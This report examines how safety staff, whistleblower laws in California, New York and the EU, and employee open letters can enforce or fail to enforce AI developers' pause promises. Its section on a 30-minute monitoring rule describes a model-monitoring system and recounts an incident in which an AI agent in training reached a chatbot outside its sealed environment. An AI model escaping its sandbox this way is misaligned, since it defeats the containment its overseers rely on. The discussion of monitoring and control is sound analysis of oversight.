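Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching a "critical capability level". If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a company governance body reviews it before general release. The framework allows for pausing development but does not commit the company to it.

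| Decision point | What safety staff contribute | Who decides | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert during training or testing (OpenAI) | Investigation of the alert | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified |
| Danger threshold (OpenAI) | Capabilities Report | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board |
| Release (OpenAI) | Safeguards Report | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board |
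| Adequacy of the risk assessment (Anthropic) | Risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval some cases need |
| General release (Google DeepMind) | Safety case | Company governance body | Not specified |

OpenAI may add another decision point during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Whoever writes those documents could then hold up training as well as release. But OpenAI was still working on rules to implement this, and it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

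### The 30-minute rule

Safety staff have more direct power over a model that is already misbehaving. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. If anything looks suspicious, automated investigators check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

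If OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Forlini reported that the activity may be an entire training run. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools.

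Under the rule, anyone who wants to continue the work has to show that it is safe, whereas normally an employee who wants to stop it has to show that it is dangerous. An on-call engineer doesn't have to persuade the chief executive to stop the work, but she may have to persuade her colleagues, because the research staff whose work would stop are also paged. OpenAI's post did not specify what happens if the teams disagree, or who decides when the work restarts.

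An incident on 20 September suggests that the teams may take longer than 30 minutes. An AI agent in training had found a way to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI's sealed environment. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The rule would have required a pause about two hours sooner for a top-priority alert, so the alert may have had a lower priority or the staff may have missed the deadline. In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If most of the delay in September came from people deciding whether to stop the work, a faster switch would have saved little time.

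Stopping one activity also disrupts a company much less than stopping a training programme. If a company is running 50 similar jobs and the staff on call stop one of them for a day, the company loses about 2% of a day's work, and it can use the idle computers for another job. Stopping all 50 for six months could put it behind its competitors. Executives can let staff decide to stop a single job because the loss is small and the decision has to be made quickly. Neither reason applies to a six-month halt. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, but the 30-minute rule does not give the paged teams the power to order a halt that wide.

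The alerts also depend on a model's behavior, so they can miss the capabilities that would trigger many promised pauses. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might behave perfectly throughout training, in which case nobody would be paged. Safety staff would find the danger in their capability tests and report it to the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make a recommendation.

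### Why executives need safety staff

Even where safety researchers can only advise, a company has trouble doing without their tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to testing its frontier models before release and documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the few people who understood its biology tests refused to sign a report they thought misleading, OpenAI would have to find other experts, delay the model, or release it without the evidence its own rules require.

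The fines for breaking those rules would be small. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, and that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, publicity and regulators' attention would probably matter more.

Safety researchers also don't have to prove that a model is dangerous. Some of OpenAI's tests can rule out a dangerous ability but cannot confirm one, and the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Following its rules, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

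Executives can dismiss a worried employee's opinion more easily than a result from the company's own tests. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on a model's abilities, with some limits for sensitive material. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore risk colleagues finding out. This protection is weaker for work that few people know about. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that even directors and senior managers may not know whether their company is following its framework, because they have much less information than the people who carry it out.

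A company also benefits from being known to employ respected safety researchers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. Safety researchers can threaten to remove that benefit by resigning, but each can resign only once and no longer runs the tests after leaving.

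### What executives still control

The Astra case also shows how much latitude executives have in interpreting a rule. The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused many Astra activities but let training and tests continue where they met its new security requirements. It could argue that these requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, or that it had never confirmed that Astra's hacking abilities were critical. A safety researcher who read the rule more strictly could have objected but could not have ordered a full halt.

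Executives can also change the rule. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it dropped that limit and said it might release a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). Its conditions included announcing the change publicly and keeping stronger safeguards than the rival. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, with Astra close to the critical threshold. The new version may well be stricter, since the company wanted it to cover safeguards throughout training. But the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations on changes to the framework, as it does on releases.

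Safety staff also depend on executives for computing power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive decides how much to provide. Every extra test uses chips that capability researchers could have used, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example of what can go wrong. The company set it up in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it had never come close to receiving 20%. OpenAI closed the team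 that month, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its work into other research groups.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company's supply grew. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, the promised 20 units would have fallen from a fifth of the total to a fortieth by 2026. The promise also gave the team no power to stop a model. The team's leaders could complain about the shortfall or leave, and Leike did both.

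In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team of about seven people. The team had mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so closing it removed a voice inside the company but probably no power over releases. The team's head, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and had left OpenAI by August.

The reported closure of the Preparedness team in July 2026 would matter more, because its job was to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies closing it. The Next Web later added to its report a company statement that the staff covering hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects. This could help, because warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who work beside the engineers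 may find problems earlier. But they may also find it harder to tell close colleagues to stop.

### Whether safety work restrains or legitimises

Some people who want AI development to stop think safety researchers make that less likely. They argue that a safety team's job is to find conditions under which a company can continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives this some support. It calls for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and its list of options doesn't include recommending that the company abandon a model for good. When OpenAI announced its partial pauses in August, Anthropic in effect used its safety researchers' work as a reason not to stop. According to Axios, it said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

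The safety researchers' best reply is that the guardrails may work. If a model is safe enough with them, the company has no reason to halt. If the researchers left, the company would probably build the same model with weaker tests. Without OpenAI's internal tests, few people would have known that Astra might be critical, and OpenAI would have had less reason to slow down. Weak safety rules don't seem to stop companies either. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks and scored none above 34%, and the companies behind them went on developing models.

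A critic of this reply can argue that governments might step in sooner if all safety researchers refused to take part, since regulators, customers and worried employees tolerate the risks partly because they believe competent people are checking them. But one researcher deciding whether to stay can't expect her departure to have that effect, because her employer would replace her and the public would go on believing that someone was checking.

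So far, safety researchers seem to have affected how and when companies develop models more than whether they do. This influence still matters for pause promises, because most of them call for a halt only until safeguards are ready. A safety researcher can help enforce such a promise if a bad result from her tests would delay the model. If executives would go ahead whatever she found, her report mostly helps them defend their decision.

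The best way to tell which is happening would be to check what executives did each time safety staff advised against going ahead. Companies rarely publish such cases, but an outside reviewer could examine them. Homewood and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and note that Anthropic and another developer, G42, had already agreed to commission such checks. Employees might tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management, although some would censor themselves. A company could respond to a bad review by delaying certain work until it complied. Under the most minimal version of the proposal, it would only acknowledge publicly that a review had taken place, without delaying any work.

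## Whistleblowing when a pause promise is broken

A single employee can report a broken pause promise, whereas a walkout takes dozens of people. Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests her company's new model and finds that it can give expert help in making a biological weapon. The company's safety framework promises to halt training at that point until stronger safeguards are ready, but a week later the training run is still going.

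To confirm that the company has broken its promise, the employee has to know the test result, whether training has continued and whether the safeguards are ready. She has seen the result, and the engineers who manage the company's chips could tell her about the training run. The safeguards are harder to check, because executives may have approved new ones, or decided that her test was inconclusive, without telling her. She may have good reason to suspect a breach but be unable to prove it.

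### When breaking a promise broke no law

Until 2026 she would have had little legal protection for reporting her suspicion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, so they might not have covered an employee who reported such a release. The report suggested that lawmakers consider covering more kinds of warning, perhaps by protecting people who report risks in good faith.

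### Reporting a breach in California

California closed much of this gap with Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must follow its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to halt training, a company that keeps training now breaks state law. The duty doesn't cover a promise an executive made only in an interview or a blog post.

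The act protects the researcher if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise this threshold as too high. Ignoring the framework is a breach of the act, so she could rely on the second ground without showing any danger.

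She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague in a similar role with the authority to investigate. The act does not protect her if she tells a journalist.

The act also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but the engineer who told her about the training run may not. The engineer still has some protection, because the act preserves other employees' rights under the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. The act made it illegal to ignore a framework, so the general law covers employees who report that too.

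If the company fired the researcher, she could sue. She would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons, a difficult standard to meet. A court could issue a temporary order against the company that would stay in force during an appeal, and could make the company pay her legal fees. The act sets no fixed fine for retaliation. Its penalty of up to $1 million is for offences such as ignoring the framework, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

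Without her report, state officials might never learn of the breach. A company must tell them about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a model that crosses a threshold in a test has usually not caused one. The company must also send them regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It doesn't have to mention in either that a training run should have stopped.

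### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act will impose the same duty to follow a published framework. Its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act has no whistleblower section. An early draft had one covering employees and contractors, but MultiState reports that the sponsor's office believed state labour law already protected most of the disclosures they would make.

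That labour law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), is broader than California's act in some respects. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects people who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. From January, an engineer in New York who refused to continue a forbidden training run might therefore have the same protection as a colleague who reported it.

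An employee in New York usually has to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to the authorities. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. If the company retaliates against her and she wins her case, she can get her job and lost pay back, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

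The largest fines are in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

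The EU's whistleblower directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act on the same day, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The directive covers current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, and lets each member state set the penalties for retaliation. It protects someone who reports a broken pause promise only if the company also breached the AI Act. The broken promise could be evidence of a breach, because companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories have to give the AI Office a framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. The researcher in San Francisco could probably use the office's encrypted reporting tool, but if her employer then fired her, she would probably have to rely on American law.

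No U.S. federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, but by June 2026 the bill had not moved beyond its referral to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August.

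The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone had broken a law. An employee anywhere in the country could use it, even if her company had withdrawn its pause promise or had made the promise outside its framework. She would still have to convince a court that she reasonably believed the model was dangerous, whereas in California she could point to the broken rule.

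| Law | In force | Who has protection | Which reports | To whom | Remedies for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Court orders and legal fees, on top of remedies under other laws |
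| New York labour law | Already in force; the duty to follow a framework starts on 1 January 2027 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Usually a supervisor first, then a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | 2 August 2026 for the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office | Set by each member state |
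| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | Current and former employees | Substantial and specific danger, or lawbreaking | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, among others | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### Reporting inside the company

Many employees would raise the matter inside the company first. California now requires large developers to give employees in safety roles an anonymous way to do so. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report what it has found and done. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not show a report to an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. This exception matters in the researcher's case because the people who let training continue may be executives.

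Developers also have to remind these employees of their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing once a year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counted this among the law's useful features. Anthropic already had a similar channel.

Outsiders have trouble judging these channels because companies publish little about them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for involving internal auditors, who could check that a company follows its framework. At a company with no independent auditors, the researcher's report could end up with the managers who had decided to continue training.

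### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

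1. They would not use contracts to stop people from criticising them over risks, or take away vested shares as punishment for it.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not punish anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

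Companies and lawmakers have since met part of the first request. OpenAI had dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' vested shares shortly before the letter appeared, and California now forbids contracts that would stop safety staff from reporting to the authorities, though not ones that would stop them from criticising the company in public. The second request is closer to being met, because anonymous reports can now reach directors in California and the regulator in Europe, but neither system includes an independent expert organisation.

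Progress on the third varies by company. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after publicly giving his estimate of the danger, while OpenAI and the three researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree about whether it fired them for speaking out.

The fourth request has made the least progress in the United States. If the researcher reported the breach to California's attorney general, heard nothing and then gave her test results to a newspaper, neither California's act nor New York's labour law would protect the disclosure to the newspaper. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time.

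### Reports of framework breaches so far

The best-known accusation of a framework breach in 2026 came from outside the company. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The watchdog could make its case from documents OpenAI had published, but it could not have done so for a breach during the training of an unannounced model.

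As of early December 2026, no employee's report to a regulator about training that continued past a pause threshold appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of these reports, which should give the first official sign of how often employees make them.

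More is known about disputes over retaliation, although these did not concern a broken promise to pause. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections, and gave a similar answer to the three researchers in October.

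California's rules on evidence were meant for disputes like these, but they help only employees whose reports are protected. The executive's concerns about children probably fell outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The researcher in the example is better placed because her company broke a written rule. She would still have to be careful about what else she did, because a manager looking for a legitimate reason to fire her might cite how she copied the test results.

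### Whether a report would come in time

Suppose the researcher reports the breach internally on 1 April, when the training run has two months left. The company's first monthly update may not reach her until 1 May, and the directors might not see her report until the end of June. If she also tells the EU's AI Office the same day, it has three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The run could be over before the directors or the AI Office respond.

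These are the latest dates, and officials sometimes move much faster. In June 2026, the White House shut down two Anthropic models after a warning from Amazon. But Amazon is a large company with good access to the government, and those models were already on sale. A single employee describing an unreleased model might have to wait longer for officials to believe her.

Even a quick response might not stop the training run. California's act lets the attorney general seek a fine but not order a halt. The original RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but MultiState notes that the final version only requires developers to report on such risks. A whistleblower's report in the United States would therefore work mainly by informing people who could put pressure on the company, perhaps its own directors or the legislators and federal officials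 to whom the attorney general may forward the report.

Fear of a report could still prevent a breach. If 30 people know that training has passed the threshold, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79%. An executive who knew this might well halt the training. If only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. It probably falls further in practice, because an anonymous report from a group of five is easy to trace, so each would be more reluctant to make one.

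Executives who meant to break a promise would therefore have a reason to restrict access to the test results. But that would make work harder for the people training the model and building its safeguards, who need to know what it can do. At companies where staff can normally ask for a summary of the results, such as OpenAI, a sudden refusal might also make them suspicious.

A company can protect itself more easily by making its promise vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They also scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If the researcher's company had promised only that it "may consider" a pause, it could have kept training without breaking any rule, and she would have had to argue that the model posed a catastrophic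 danger. California's law may encourage vague wording, because a company can now be fined for breaking a precise promise.

### Hidden breaches and rewritten promises

Whistleblowing suits hidden breaches best, because employees can then tell directors or officials something new. A company that openly rewrites its promise has already revealed the change, and California allows such rewrites if the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in February 2026, it announced and defended the change. Employees who disagreed could object or resign, but the change itself was already public and wasn't obviously illegal.

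The 30 days could cause confusion. If executives changed the threshold the day after the researcher's test, she might report a breach of the published framework without knowing that the company had replaced it. She would probably still be protected, since her belief was reasonable. It is less clear whether the company would have broken the law, because the act does not specify which version applies before the new one is published.

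An employee could also help if a company lied about why it rewrote a promise. Suppose the company says it raised its threshold because the science improved, while internal messages show that executives raised it because the new model had just failed the old test. California forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The employee could therefore report the false explanation, even though the company was free to change the threshold. But she would need to have seen the messages, and executives can limit those to far fewer people than would know about a test result.

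## Open letters and internal campaigns

When a company acts openly, employees who object have nothing to reveal to a regulator, so they usually write a letter or campaign inside the company. Staff at frontier developers did this several times in 2026, over military contracts, political spending and the speed of AI development. None of the largest campaigns asked an employer to pause development, but their results suggest which demands companies grant.

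### What the July 2026 statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, says that the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. It argues that society might therefore need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

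The signatories did not ask any company to pause now, so a developer could start its largest training run the next day without contradicting the statement.

The signatories didn't define the tools. Experts who spoke to Nolan said companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once, with some way to verify that everyone was slowing down. Some compared this to nuclear arms control. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted companies to start by telling the public more about their training runs and internal use of models. The Decoder reported that his colleague Joshua Achiam signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

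Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, thought it was skilfully drafted to attract people with such different views. It separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and left the worst dangers vague. These choices also make the signatures hard to interpret, because Sawyer's counts as much as that of a colleague who wants development to stop immediately.

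### Who organised it and who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. No individual employee appears to have publicly claimed credit for the idea. OpenAI employees signed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. He also said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

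The statement had 1,134 signatures by the evening of its release, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It had 1,224 the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (Le360, 2026) gives a total of 1,273 for 30 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 for 2 August. About 86% of these had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names privately beforehand. Only another 190 people signed after that, despite days of news coverage and the approval of two large employers.

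Five of Anthropic's co-founders signed, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive. OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had also signed by August. Mowshowitz did not list Altman among the leading OpenAI signatories, and he found the absence of anyone from xAI conspicuous. A copy of the list from the first day also includes staff outside research, such as recruiters, salespeople and a content producer.

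### Whether staff moved their employers

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. OpenAI expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed it and that the company had already reached a similar conclusion in its own research.

The companies may have moved because their researchers wanted them to. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman and Amodei in the debate over AI safety. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

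On the other reading, the companies adopted a request that required almost nothing of them. They had published similar proposals in June, and the July statement left the next step to the government. That week OpenAI also supported *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending models that anyone can download and modify, which 235 companies had signed by early August. Such models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because a developer can't recall a model once other people have copies. OpenAI could support both letters because neither required it to change its plans.

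The other two large employers on the list, Google and Meta, had 191 and 62 signatories on the first day, but neither company appears to have endorsed the statement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the same day for spreading "personal superintelligence" widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta's chief AI scientist was among the signatories, but staff still did not win Zuckerberg over. Fewer employees signed at Meta, so the comparison can't show whether more signatures would have helped.

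The endorsements fit the second reading better. But employees can influence a company in ways that take longer to appear, and both companies went further in the following months. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models, and the first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He had started a second essay by early December. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its proposals, which include a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". An executive who has endorsed her employees' statement may find it awkward to resist its conclusions later, but she may also have been moving toward them for her own reasons.

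According to Curi's sources, one such reason was that politicians and the public had become more hostile to AI, and executives who thought some regulation was inevitable wanted to shape it. It is unclear whether the statement contributed to OpenAI's August halts, since the company was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in.

### How critics and governments responded

Critics called the statement naive about China and described it as virtue signaling and an attempt at regulatory capture, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Others asked why companies needed Washington's help to stop work they could stop themselves. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made this objection to Amodei's September essay.

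The signatories had partly answered this in advance by pointing to the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. But competition doesn't explain why they asked their employers for nothing. For example, each company could have promised to give inspectors access to its data centres if its rivals did the same. John Schulman's call for voluntary coordination came closest to such a proposal.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised the statement for saying too little. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but thought that "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacking incident to human extinction. He also doubted that security measures would restrain machines much smarter than people. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a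 blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

The federal government does not appear to have promised the international effort the signatories requested. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that policymakers elsewhere were divided over how to respond to Amodei's essay.

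State lawmakers Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California called on the companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, according to Wiener's office. Unlike the July statement, their request calls for action by the companies.

### Letters against military work

Staff have more experience opposing military contracts. After the 2018 protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, Google gave up the contract and published AI principles. It promised not to develop technology designed to cause harm, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

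In February 2026, the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing these uses. Nearly 1,000 people eventually signed. The organisers told Axios that they did not work for any AI company.

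The letter described the problem as one of coordination. It said the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. A shared list of names could reassure Google employees that people at OpenAI felt as they did, but executives were the ones negotiating, and the list couldn't reassure Google's executives about what OpenAI's executives would do.

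OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Altman later admitted that the company had rushed it, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The admission was a small concession to people who had opposed a deal on those terms. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing, so executives at the other companies could see how they might be penalised if they refused too.

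In April, hundreds of AI researchers at Google tried again with a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They urged him to refuse to provide Google's AI for classified military work and warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Pichai does not appear to have made that commitment. The union vote by Google's British AI staff that spring suggests many of them no longer expected letters to be enough.

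Google's negotiations over classified work also make the 2018 victory look less durable. Employees had ended one contract and obtained a set of principles, but eight years later a much larger workforce had to argue about military AI again. A company that paused development after a staff campaign could likewise resume once its organisers had left or stopped paying attention.

### The dispute over OpenAI's political spending

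OpenAI's staff had more success when they objected to the politics of the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres. The Brockmans had already given half of the money.

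At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its links to Leading the Future. One of them described the meeting to Transformer, whose *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* gives the fullest account of the spring dispute. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

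On 1 June, OpenAI published a post denying that it directed Leading the Future or knew about its operations. Lovely reported in Semafor, based on internal Slack messages, that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview that day. By then the company evidently thought it needed to satisfy its own staff. Jason Wolfe, a researcher, was happy with the post, and another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. OpenAI also dropped its support for the liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one in Illinois.

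Some of this reassurance was weaker than it seemed. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the head of an affiliated non-profit had texted Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had given any money. Employees who believed the post would have stopped pressing before they learned any of this.

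Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that, by mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. They gave about $31,000 each on average, but their total was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. The donations probably mattered more as publicity than as campaign funds. A month later, Pho and Waldron (2026) described OpenAI's workers as siding with their main competitor in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*.

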